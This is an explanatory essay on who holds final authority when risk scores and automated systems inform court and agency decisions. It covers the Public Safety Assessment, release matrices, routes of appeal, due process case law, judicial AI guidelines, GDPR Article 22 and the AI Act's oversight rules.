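# Who decides when algorithms inform courts and public agencies, and how their decisions can be appealed

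## How an algorithm's prediction enters a decision, and the ways to challenge one

Courts and public agencies in many countries use algorithms to help decide matters such as whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, how long a prison sentence should be, who receives a visa, and how much home care an older person gets. Some of these are predictive algorithms, which turn data about a person into a score or forecast, such as the risk of reoffending. Others are rule-based systems, which apply fixed, written rules and do not learn from past cases. With both kinds, someone must hold final authority, the legal power to settle the outcome whatever the algorithm recommends. The person affected also needs recourse, a way to have the decision explained or changed, or to be compensated for it.

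Formal rules usually make clear who has final authority, but that authority is less clear in practice because many people influence a score before the decision is made. Following a single case helps show how.

### From data to decision

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial, and on what conditions. Judges in Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey, Utah and many counties elsewhere have the results of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when they make this decision. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, developed the score from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which trains courts to use it. The researchers looked for the facts that best predicted a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime. They kept nine,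 covering age, the current charge, criminal record and past attendance at court.

Anyone can work out a score from the points in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). For example, an invented defendant, aged 30, is under arrest for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction and one missed hearing in the past two years. The pending charge adds 1 point to his total for failure to appear, the conviction adds 1 and the missed hearing adds 2. These 4 points convert to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 (lowest risk) to 6. The pending charge adds 3 points to his total for new arrest, the conviction adds 1 and the missed hearing adds 1. These 5 points also convert to a score of 4. He has 2 points toward the "violence flag," which requires 4.

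Before using the PSA, each place has to write its own release conditions matrix, a table that matches scores to conditions, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains. This defendant's two 4s therefore lead to different recommendations in different places. The Montana Judicial Branch's *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) puts him at Release Level 2 of three, which means court reminders and a check-in with a case manager at least once a month. In California, the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix* puts him at Level 1, the lowest. A matrix from the City of New Orleans appears to put him at risk level 4 of five. That is a big spread for the same man with the same record, even though the levels do not carry identical conditions from place to place.

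The judge then hears the lawyers, reviews the rest of the file, and decides. If the decision departs from the algorithm's result, officials call it an override.

### Four places where authority can sit

Designers have more power over these decisions than a courtroom hearing suggests. Had the same defendant been 22, he would have gained 2 points for new arrest and moved from a 4 to a 5, which in Calaveras would have raised him from Level 1 to Level 2. Different people chose the age cutoff and the matrix, and they do not always agree. Montana automatically raises anyone facing a repeat drunk-driving charge, or a charge of assaulting a partner or family member, to at least Level 2. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises against such automatic increases, on the ground that they can undermine the research behind the tool. In New Jersey the designers include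 court administrators, who have proposed changes to the release recommendations that follow from a PSA. According to New Jersey Courts, charges such as murder, sexual assault and carjacking already led to a recommendation of detention.

By law, the judge makes the decision. A public brochure from New Jersey Courts lists as a myth the claim that an algorithm has replaced judges. Judges also see information that the scores leave out. In *State v. C.W.* (2017), for example, the New Jersey Appellate Division had to consider how much weight to give a juvenile record, because the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives it no points.

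An official's authority in practice depends on how the official uses the algorithm's result. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, and it can mean that the output effectively determines a decision the judge signs. A single case rarely shows whether this has happened. In the New Jersey Supreme Court case *New Jersey v. S.N.* (2018), the defendant was charged with sexually assaulting his stepdaughter. He scored 1 out of 6 on both scales, the best possible result, but his PSA report ended with "No Release Recommended." The trial judge detained him, citing that recommendation along with the seriousness of the charge, the possible prison term and his dual citizenship. Nobody can say whether the judge would have ruled differently without the recommendation.

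Procedural rules can also make judges more likely to follow the recommendation. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *2021 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2021), a judge whose release order goes against the risk assessment's recommendation must explain why in writing. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Baker* (2017), a judge had released a defendant despite a recommendation of detention without giving written reasons, and the justices sent the case back for them. Requiring reasons is sensible, but it makes disagreeing slightly more work than agreeing. A court rule at issue in New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Appeal* (2017) favored the recommendation more strongly. It let a judge treat a recommendation against release as enough to overcome the legal presumption in favor of release if the defense didn't answer it. The New Jersey Supreme Court revised the rule in 2018. It also allowed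 detainees to reopen their hearings if the judge had relied solely on such a recommendation, the recommendation rested only on the type of charge, and the statute did not already presume detention for that charge.

Lawyers call a decision solely automated when no person takes a meaningful part before it takes effect. A PSA report is not such a decision, because a judge makes the final one. Even so, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) forbids staff to calculate the scores by hand, to avoid human error. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but it doesn't prevent wrong inputs. Suppose the prosecutor had dropped the shoplifter's pending charge and no one had updated the database. Without that charge, his new-arrest points would fall from 5 to 2 and his score from 4 to 2, which in Montana would move him down to Level 1. He has a fair chance of catching the mistake, because the same requirements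 make courts list all nine factors and all three scores in the report. Defendants elsewhere have had less information. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the company behind a sentencing score kept its workings secret.

A reviewer who hears a challenge and has the power to replace the original decision can hold more authority than the judge or official who made it, but only over decisions that people challenge.

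### Predictions and fixed rules

The PSA counts as a prediction because researchers fitted its points to what earlier defendants did. Like a rule-based system, it uses the same table of points for every defendant. Its score therefore describes a group. Among Montana cases that closed between 2023 and 2025, 62 percent of people with a new-arrest score of 4 were not arrested again before trial. What the shoplifter does next cannot show whether his own score of 4 was right.

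A decision based on a fixed rule is easier to check than one based on a prediction. If the law grants a benefit to people below a certain income and the software cuts off someone who earns less, anyone can show the mistake by checking that person's income against the statute. But the software will usually make the same mistake for everyone in the same position. The best-known example is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income.

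Many systems combine predictions with fixed rules. Montana's drunk-driving adjustment is a fixed rule applied on top of a prediction, and the judge receives both as a single release level. The difference between the two matters less to the question of final authority than one might expect. With either one, people not involved in the case have settled much of the answer before the official opens the file, and someone has to decide whether the official may depart from it. The tool that sorts older Australians into levels of home care raises that question as much as any crime forecast does.

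### The ladder of challenge

Someone who loses before the first body to decide a case may have several ways to challenge the decision. These differ in who reviews it, what the reviewer may consider, and what the reviewer can do about it.

| Route | Who decides | New evidence? | Can the reviewer substitute a new decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Another official in the same agency | Usually | Yes |
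| Merits review | An independent tribunal | Yes | Yes |
| Judicial review | A court | Rarely | Rarely; it usually sends the case back |
| Appeal between courts | A higher court | Rarely; it works from the record below | Sometimes |
| Complaint to an ombudsman | An independent investigator | Yes, and the ombudsman can gather it | No; the ombudsman recommends |

Internal review is the cheapest way to challenge a decision and the least independent, because the reviewer generally works with the same rules and software. If the original decision was solely automated, the reviewer may be the first person to see the case. A review after the decision by someone with the power to change the result is called human intervention, as distinct from human involvement, which comes before the decision.

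Merits review goes further. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) describes the Australian system, in which a tribunal takes the place of the original decision-maker and makes the "correct or preferable" decision on all the evidence, including evidence the agency never had. The tribunal's decision binds the agency. Many applicants appear without a lawyer, and applications about social security are free, though other kinds can cost up to A$3,496. Between July 2023 and May 2024, the median case against Services Australia, the benefits agency, took 16 weeks, while the median case against the Department of Home Affairs, which handles visas, took 127 weeks.

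Judicial review is narrower, because the court considers only whether the agency acted lawfully. If the court finds that it did not, it will normally send the decision back to the agency rather than remake it. An agency can follow every legal step and still rely on an algorithm's score that is wrong about the person, and the court may have no reason to check the score's accuracy.

An appeal from one court to another falls somewhere between the two. The higher court may find that a decision was wrong and still leave the new decision to the trial judge. In *S.N.* the intermediate court found that the judge should not have detained the defendant, and it released him on conditions it set itself. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed that the detention was an abuse of discretion but sent the case back for the trial judge to set the conditions, because a trial judge, unlike an appeal court, hears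 and sees the witnesses.

An ombudsman can examine a pattern across many cases, which gives it a wider view than a tribunal has in a single case. For its 2024 investigation, the Commonwealth Ombudsman served notices on four agencies, read their internal documents, held 14 interviews and issued three recommendations. Such an investigation doesn't change any individual's outcome unless the agency agrees to act.

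### What a fair procedure requires

Lawyers in many countries agree on the basics of procedural fairness. The person affected by a decision should get notice of it, the reasons for it, a chance to respond, and an impartial decision-maker. The American version rests largely on two cases about government benefits, neither of which involved software.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents on welfare. When a caseworker and a supervisor agreed that someone no longer qualified, the city sent that person a letter explaining why and gave them seven days to ask a higher official to review the record. Recipients could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person or question witnesses. They could get a full hearing before an independent state officer only after their payments had stopped.

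The Court held that a hearing after payments ended came too late, because cutting off aid during a dispute "may deprive an eligible recipient of the very means by which to live." Before ending payments, the city had to give adequate notice with detailed reasons and let recipients present their case orally, confront adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. The decision-maker had to base the decision on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, state the reasons for it, and have taken no part in the determination under review. Justice Black dissented, objecting that the government would have to keep paying people it believed ineligible until a hearing was over, and that the majority was writing its own sense of fairness into the Constitution.

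By *Goldberg*'s standard, a letter that gave a welfare recipient a risk score and nothing else would probably fail, since nobody can answer a number without knowing what went into it. But *Goldberg* turned out to be the high-water mark. Six years later George Eldridge, whose disability benefits had stopped after a state agency decided that he had recovered, asked for the same kind of hearing in advance. He lost by six votes to two, according to the case summary at FindLaw (2024), and Justice Brennan, who had written *Goldberg*, was one of the two. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the U.S. Supreme Court set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution demands:

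1. The private interest at stake, meaning what the person stands to lose.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of any additional safeguard.
3. The government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the additional safeguard would cost.

On balance, the Court decided that Eldridge was not entitled to a hearing before his benefits ended. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so the Court judged the typical loss to be less severe than in *Goldberg*, even though a worker whose benefits were wrongly ended could wait more than a year for a final decision. Doctors' reports are also easier to assess on paper than a welfare recipient's credibility. Eldridge could also seek a fresh reconsideration by the state agency, a hearing before an administrative law judge, discretionary review by an Appeals Council, and then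 review by a court.

The risk-of-error factor is difficult for anyone facing an algorithm. The Court wrote that it looks to the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions," so a claimant may need to know how often the whole system goes wrong, which one person can rarely find out. Even the lawyers in *Mathews* could not agree on a figure. Reversal rates ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 percent, depending on which decisions one counted. The Court gave these rates limited weight because claimants could add new medical evidence as their cases proceeded, so a reversal did not necessarily mean that the agency had been wrong.

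### Four views of who should have the last word

People disagree about who should have the final say when an algorithm informs a decision. Many lawyers and legislators hold that a human must make the final decision and treat the algorithm's result as advice. Others would let a machine decide first, as long as a human hears the appeal. Some want the algorithm's result to bind the official, because overrides can bring back the inconsistency that the agency bought the system to remove. Others think control should be exercised before a system is adopted, when it can still be refused.

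## The view that a human must make the final decision

Most people who hold this view accept that a judge or official may read an algorithm's score or recommendation, so long as that person then makes up their own mind and is accountable for the result. Judges have made the case most fully, in guidelines that courts and international bodies issued in 2025 and 2026. European data protection law has contained a version of the rule for agencies since the 1970s.

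### The rule that courts have adopted

In October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It commits the courts to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making." AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case or displace judicial reasoning," Birss wrote, as quoted by the news site Legal Cheek. Rose (2026) reported in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that a judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

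Quebec's courts are stricter. Their four chief justices signed the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* on August 31, 2026, and declared judging an exclusively human act that no judge may delegate, even in part. A judge should not use generative AI if the purpose or effect is to settle the outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or formulate reasons. A judge may have it summarize a witness's testimony in order and without comment, but only the judge may decide which parts matter. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), the chief justices felt some urgency because La Presse had found in March that a Quebec judgment cited nonexistent cases.

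The Quebec guidelines end with a checklist for judges that covers whether they did their own analysis before consulting the tool and whether they can set aside any of its suggestions without giving a justification. New Jersey's bail statute, by contrast, requires a judge who departs from the recommendation to explain why in writing.

International bodies take a similar view. In London on December 4, 2025, UNESCO launched 15 principles for the use of AI in courts (Digital Watch, *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*). They include human oversight of decisions and, according to Odisha Plus (2025), a requirement that judges be able to explain to a litigant how a tool reached its result. In its guidelines on generative AI for courts, the Council of Europe says that states must always guarantee effective access to a human judge.

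None of these documents binds a judge the way a statute does, and the Quebec guidelines are expressly recommendations. Most of them also deal more with chatbots than with risk scores. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, did address scores in his 2026 review of England's criminal courts. He warned that predictive tools carry too much potential for bias and should not replace human judgment, according to Legal Cheek's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* (2026). Quebec's distinction between describing facts and deciding which ones matter would also be hard to apply to a risk score such as the PSA, because its nine factors and their fixed weights are already a choice about what matters.

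### Someone who answers for the outcome

Quebec's chief justices wrote that generative AI "possesses neither judgment nor conscience and is not subject to any form of accountability," in CFJC Today's translation. A judge who uses it therefore cannot blame it for a mistake. Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, made the same argument in *AI and Civil Justice* (2026). He pointed out that judges swear an oath to deliver justice, equity and mercy without fear or favor, and that lawyers answer to a regulator, while the AI platforms belong to a few mostly American corporations that owe the United Kingdom no loyalty.

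This is a good argument for having a named person answer for every decision, but it doesn't show that this person must have made the decision. A minister answers for thousands of letters that somebody else wrote, and a judge could answer for judgments that a machine wrote. In 2023 Birss became the first British judge known to have used ChatGPT for part of a judgment. He said that he took full responsibility for the text and that the tool had only done a task whose answer he already knew. That is a sensible limit. It allows a judge to vouch for a paragraph summarizing the law, but vouching for a forecast of someone's behavior is much harder, because nobody in the courtroom knows in advance what that person will do.

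Briggs himself asked whether litigants who expect a human judge would really be getting one if an AI system reached the decision and drafted the judgment, and the judge merely approved its plan and reviewed its draft. He also asked whether judges who only review would keep the skills that reviewing takes. Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026) reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, then England's senior civil judge, thought a judge facing 1,000 machine recommendations would end up approving them. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, expects the problem to get worse as machines improve, because people stop checking a tool that is usually right. The human in the loop can then become a rubber stamp, he warned in remarks carried in the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия*.

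In Brazil, even formal responsibility for a decision can depend on which tool the judge uses. Under a 2025 resolution that Briggs described, judges who use a commercial chatbot are personally and entirely responsible for the resulting decision, while there is no equivalent liability for tools that the courts supply. That may be fair to judges, who did not choose the court's software, but it leaves the person who lost the case less sure who was at fault.

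The accountability argument holds only if the person who answers for the outcome had enough time and knowledge to reach a different one. Its supporters don't always state this condition. Judges often lack the knowledge. HackerNoon's *Courts Are Drowning in Cases* reports that in a 2024 UNESCO survey, 44 percent of people working in courts had used AI tools, but only 9 percent had received any training or information about them.

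### What the data left out

Supporters also argue that cases involve things no dataset contains. Quebec's chief justices hold that AI cannot understand the human, social and legal setting of a particular case. Rediff's *CJI Urges Caution On AI In Judiciary, Emphasises Human Element* (2026) reported that India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, said in April 2026 that AI cannot engage with the moral questions that often underlie legal ones. Lord Reed, president of the UK Supreme Court, gave students the example of his court's 87-page ruling on the legal meaning of "woman." He said such a question "requires judgement and there is no mathematical solution" (Botsford, 2026, *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases*).

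The argument is plainly right about a score like the PSA, which uses nine inputs and cannot take account of anything else. If the shoplifter from the previous section missed his hearing because he was in the hospital, he gets the same 2 points as someone who left the state, and only a person reading the file can tell the two apart.

The argument is weaker against a system that can read the whole file, including hospital records. Its supporters then have to identify something other than information that machines lack. Briggs thinks humans reason better than AI for now, but he allows that this may change and bases his case mainly on equity and mercy. That is a different kind of claim, because someone could accept that a machine predicts which defendants deserve leniency as well as any judge does and still believe that only another person is entitled to grant it.

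Knowing more also doesn't guarantee a better decision. A judge who reads the hospital letter also sees the defendant's manner, accent and clothes, which may influence the ruling. In 2018, under community pressure, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was good at locating dangerous water pipes and went back to having people choose where to look. Its crews then found defective pipes far less often. A later section covers the evidence on how judges and officials use their freedom to depart from a score.

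### Reasons

A losing party is entitled to know why it lost. Quebec's chief justices say the opacity of AI tools is enough on its own to justify caution, and add that generative AI cannot explain its reasoning in the legal sense of the word. According to Odisha Plus, UNESCO's principle means in practice that courts should not use a tool for substantive decisions if nobody can explain the tool's rationale.

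But that is a reason to refuse opaque tools, and many tools are not opaque. The shoplifter can see from the PSA's table exactly how many points his missed hearing added to his score. Few judges could say as precisely how much it affected their decision. A fixed income limit in a benefits program is even clearer. The reasons people write for their decisions can also be poor evidence of what moved them. In *New Jersey v. S.N.*, for example, the trial judge's reasons do not show how much the recommendation counted.

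What a table of points cannot do is reply. When a defendant argues that his missed hearing should not count against him, a judge has to accept the argument or say what is wrong with it. *Goldberg v. Kelly* protected exactly this exchange when it let welfare recipients speak to the person deciding their case. It is the better half of the argument from reasons, and it concerns listening as much as explaining. (How much of a score's working a person may demand to see is a separate legal question, which comes up with appeals.)

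### Independence

*Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025) is a report to the UN General Assembly by Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. She argues that human rights treaties already require access to a human judge because they promise everyone an independent and impartial tribunal. Similarly, she holds that the right to choose one's lawyer requires a human lawyer (Scoop, *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use*). She concludes that the judiciary itself must be responsible for adopting any technology that might affect how judges decide.

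The worry is about who controls the software. A government that is not allowed to phone a judge about a case could still choose the tool that advises the judge, or set the threshold at which the tool recommends detention. Lord Reed pointed to a related problem, that a few companies in one country own the leading AI systems. Birss's answer in England is a central steering group under the lead AI judge, and AI tools will reach the judiciary only through that group.

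Arguments based on independence carry weight for courts, but they do not apply to agencies. Welfare caseworkers and visa officers are not independent and aren't meant to be, since they follow the policy of a department that answers to a minister. Replacing them with software therefore does not deprive applicants of an independent decision-maker. These arguments support having a human on the tribunal that hears the appeal, but they give little support for having one make the initial decision, so the requirement for a human decision in agencies has had to rest on other grounds.

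### The rule for agencies, from 1978 to the GDPR

The rule that a human must make the final decision began in France. In 1974 the press revealed a government plan to link official files through a single identity number, and the uproar led to the data protection law of January 6, 1978. Its second article barred courts from using an automated profile of a person as a basis for any decision that assessed the person's conduct. Agencies and companies could use a profile in such decisions, but not as the sole basis. In 2018 France relaxed the rule for agencies but kept the one for courts.

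Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive spread the weaker version across the Union. It gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for example, their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. In 1992 the European Commission had warned that a machine's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility, a problem known as automation bias. Yet Article 15 applied only when no human took part in the decision, so it did not cover officials who deferred to the machine.

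Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, kept that structure. It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The article covers profiling but no longer requires it, so it can apply to a fixed rule that cuts off a benefit as well as to a prediction. The regulation does not cover criminal investigations.

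Three exceptions allow an organization to decide by machine alone: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When relying on a contract or consent, the organization must at least offer human intervention, a chance for people to state their view, and a way to contest the result. When a law authorizes the decision, the article requires only "suitable" safeguards, which that law defines, although a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the regulation, lists human intervention among them. Tighter limits apply to health data and other sensitive information.

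Agencies act mostly under statutes, so the exception they are most likely to use has the vaguest guarantee. Some countries have filled this gap sensibly. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a statute permits it and the official would have had no discretion or room for judgment. This addresses the argument about missing data by keeping a person involved whenever a decision requires judgment.

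### When a score counts as the decision

An obvious way around Article 22 is to have someone click "approve" on each automated decision. European data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidance they adopted in 2018. They said that routinely applying the machine's result does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

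The EU Court of Justice went further on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman whom the judgment calls OQ had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it only passed the score to the lender, which made the decision.

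The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost every case. The judges were also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender made a decision, because OQ could not use Article 22 against SCHUFA and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

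This was a considerable victory for the human-authority view because it gave more weight to what officials actually do than to their titles. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency whose caseworkers nearly always follow a score may be making solely automated decisions without knowing it. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered the issue that same month, in a case about software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. It sent the case back for findings on how far the estimate determined what the employment service's counselors did.

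The judgment does not define "strongly", however, although much depends on the word. A lender who follows the score 99 times in 100 surely draws strongly on it, but one who follows it 80 times might do so either because the score is decisive or because they looked at each file and agreed. Telling these explanations apart requires records of what happened when the lender had grounds to disagree with the score, which a single applicant won't have.

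### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires manufacturers to design "high-risk" systems so that a person can effectively oversee them. These systems include tools that assess eligibility for public benefits, examine visa and asylum applications, or help judges research and apply the law. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

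None of this requires a human to make the decision. Article 14 requires that someone be able to override the system, and an agency could comply even if its staff never did so. One of the Act's recitals comes closer to the judges' position, stating that the final decision in court must remain human-driven, but recitals are not binding on their own. The Act also probably excludes much of the simplest software, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so a European system like Robodebt might well fall outside Article 14 but still be covered by Article 22.

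Article 14 doesn't apply to these uses yet. It was to apply from August 2, 2026, but that year's amendments to the Act moved the date to December 2, 2027.

### Huq's objection

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq accepted that the law was moving toward such a right but argued that the case for it was weak. He wrote that no jurisdiction had precisely defined the right, clearly justified it, or said where it should apply. His analysis covered American courts as well as the GDPR. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court barred judges from treating a risk score as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender could safely stay in the community.

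Huq considered four possible justifications for a right to a human decision. Human decisions might be more accurate across the population. People might have an interest in taking part in the decision and receiving reasons. The state might owe everyone reasoned and individual treatment, or machine decisions might harm society beyond the person concerned. He concluded that none of these supports a general right, partly because human and machine decisions are less distinct than they look, since people choose the data, the target and the threshold. On his reading, supporters want a human to be involved after the machine has produced its result and before it takes effect.

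Huq would replace the right to a human decision with one that people could enforce in court, "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision." A score is calibrated if its forecasts come true at the stated rate. For example, of the people given a 60 percent risk of missing court, about 60 percent do miss it. Huq would also use this right to address due process, privacy and discrimination, so he means more by "well-calibrated" than statisticians do.

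He needs to, because calibration in the narrow sense guarantees rather little. If 30 percent of all defendants miss court, a tool that gives everyone a 30 percent risk is perfectly calibrated and perfectly useless. Nor does calibration rule out unequal treatment. Imagine a tool that puts people at either 60 or 20 percent risk of a new arrest and is right about both rates in two neighborhoods of 100 defendants each:

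| | Neighborhood A | Neighborhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored at 60 percent | 50 people, 30 arrested | 20 people, 12 arrested |
| Scored at 20 percent | 50 people, 10 arrested | 80 people, 16 arrested |
| Never arrested again | 60 | 72 |
| Of those, scored at 60 percent | 20 (33 percent) | 8 (11 percent) |

The tool is calibrated in both places, yet a harmless person in A is three times as likely to get the high score as a harmless person in B. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, and that isn't a technical decision.

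The complaint about definition is somewhat weaker than it was in 2020, because the SCHUFA judgment has established when a score amounts to a decision and Quebec's judges have listed the tasks they will not hand over. For a justification, supporters of the human rule can turn to the Polish journal article *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human"). It argues that the fair-trial articles of the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights implicitly require a human judge and should do so explicitly. This conflicts with Huq's position less than it first seems to, because he limits machine decisions to matters that come up in large numbers with plenty of past data, which excludes many civil and criminal trials. The remaining disagreement is over bail, sentencing and welfare.

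In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offered a reply that covers those cases. They argued that in a democracy, the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. Unlike software, a judge who jails someone could one day be put on trial. This argument doesn't depend on accuracy, so more accurate software doesn't weaken it. But it relies heavily on the idea that judges in practice feel exposed to the same treatment as a defendant who shoplifts.

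Briggs calls this a democratic question, which the public should settle rather than theorists or judges, because the public uses the courts and pays for them. He guesses that most taxpayers would let a robot settle a dispute over a secondhand kettle from eBay but would want a human to decide if they could lose their liberty, their home or access to their children. He expects views on where to draw that line to change. A right to a human decision that rests on public preference is easy to justify as long as the preference lasts, but a legislature could withdraw it once people object more to the cost of judges than to the idea of a machine deciding.

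## The view that a machine may decide first if a human hears the appeal

A right to a human decision is expensive because a government has to pay someone to decide even the cases that nobody disputes. It could save most of that money by letting software make the first decision and having a human decide only the cases that people contest. The idea interests judges as well as agencies with backlogs, and by late 2026 the parliaments of Britain, New Zealand and Australia had each passed a version of it.

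### Minutes instead of years

The usual example is compensation for an injury, which English judges set largely by looking at earlier awards. Vos (2025) said in *What a difference a year makes* that an AI could do this in a couple of minutes, while the wait for a judge might be two years. He added that nobody could really tell him why an AI should not do it.

Many disputes never reach a judge. Vos (2026) estimated in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* that some 15 million people in England and Wales have a civil dispute every year. Someone owed £300 gains little from a right to a human judge if going to court costs more than that. A quick decision by a machine may be the only decision available to them, and this is probably the best argument for the view.

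Machines already decide disputes first on a large scale outside the courts. Vos (2026) said in a speech, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, that eBay settles 60 million disputes a year within 24 hours, 90 percent of them without a human. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, cite evidence that eBay customers who have had a dispute are more likely to come back than those who never had one. This shows that they were content with the process, but not that the outcomes were right. eBay's users also chose to trade there, and the stakes are usually small.

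The main attraction for agencies is consistency. In one US Social Security office in 2011, the 15 busiest judges granted from under 10 percent to over 90 percent of the disability claims they heard, so a claimant's chances depended heavily on which judge got the file. Software would treat identical files the same way. Coglianese and Lai argue that an agency may find it easier to fix a mistake in one program than to retrain a large staff.

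Limiting human review to appeals also has an advantage over requiring a human to approve every result. The reviewer has fewer cases, and each comes with someone's reason for thinking the machine was wrong. In December 2025 the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for small construction disputes that the parties argue on documents alone. It drafts each award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft. Because most drafts will look fine, reviewers may begin to rubber-stamp them, a risk Vos and others have warned about.

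### What Vos accepts and what he opposes

Vos is easy to misread on this subject because he mixes forecasts with recommendations. His forecasts have become bolder. In a speech at Durham University in May 2025, Vos (2025) withdrew an earlier statement that people would never accept machines making emotional decisions about their lives. He recalled a school debate in which most people thought the public would never accept cameras enforcing speed limits. He conceded that some people might prefer a machine to decide who gets custody of a child, because it takes the emotion out. By August 2026 he thought it "quite likely" that people would come to accept machine decisions in small disputes at first instance, for economic reasons.

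In the same August lecture, Vos said that courts should not impose a machine's decision on anyone who has not given fully informed consent. Parties to a contract may agree to a machine arbitrator. But he argued that the right to a human judge in criminal, civil, family and administrative cases is so deeply entrenched that only legislation could change it. He also doubts that an AI could ever be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees, although he told his Durham audience that he could see both sides.

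Vos uses a pension to explain why courts are different. The government may use AI to set the amount, he said in Edinburgh in April 2026, but a final judicial decision is "your last chance to assert your rights." If the pension software makes a mistake, the pensioner can challenge it and a court can correct it. If the last court also relies on a machine and the machine is wrong, the pensioner has no further appeal. Vos had said in October 2025 that Parliament is unlikely to change the law to reverse one ordinary award.

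This is a good reason to keep a human in the last court, but it gives little reason to require one in the first. A trial judge's ruling, like a pension office's decision, is not final if the loser can appeal it. Vos raised this problem himself in Durham but did not resolve it. The "difficulty with this analysis," he said, is that if an appeal to a human judge remains, many people will ask why machines should not take the routine decisions below.

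Vos's other reasons apply to trial courts too. He thinks machines may never fully match human empathy and insight, and he worries that the law will stop developing if decisions reflect the state of the software at one moment. Human appeal judges could keep developing the law if enough interesting cases reached them, but people who never appeal would still have their cases decided without human empathy.

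Consent is supposed to deal with what remains, but he expects the parties' agreement to become "automatic" once they realize that the machine is much faster and cheaper. That forecast is a problem for his principle. If an injured claimant needs money for care and can have a machine's figure today or a judge's in two years, she will probably agree to the machine's. Her consent would be informed but not very free, and a government could get more of it by letting the queue for judges grow. Consent would mean more if a judge's decision were also reasonably quick to get.

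Vos has not promised everyone a human appeal. In April he said that human judges "will surely still be needed" for final appellate decisions about people's basic legal rights. In August he said people would disagree about whether to keep a final human appeal in every case. His position therefore leaves open a system in which someone owed £300 agrees to let a machine decide the claim and no human ever reviews it.

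### Coglianese's argument about American law

Vos is wary of machines in courts but fairly relaxed about them in agencies. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued more fully for using them in agencies. He and Lai concluded that American administrative law contains "no intrinsic legal barriers" to AI, even where it replaces the official altogether.

Coglianese and Lai base their due process argument on the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Software does not change what the person stands to lose. If it makes fewer mistakes and costs less than officials do, the other two factors count in its favor, and they suggest that due process might one day even require agencies to use it. They also think an agency can usually satisfy a court's demand for reasons by explaining in general terms how it designed the algorithm and what data the algorithm uses.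 Coglianese compares the algorithm to a thermometer. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works.

Comparing the software to a thermometer is of limited help, because anyone who doubts a thermometer can check it against a second one, whereas the only check on a finding that a claimant is fit to work is another judgment about the same claimant, which an appeal provides. Software that is accurate on average can also be badly wrong about unusual people, whom *Mathews* does little to protect.

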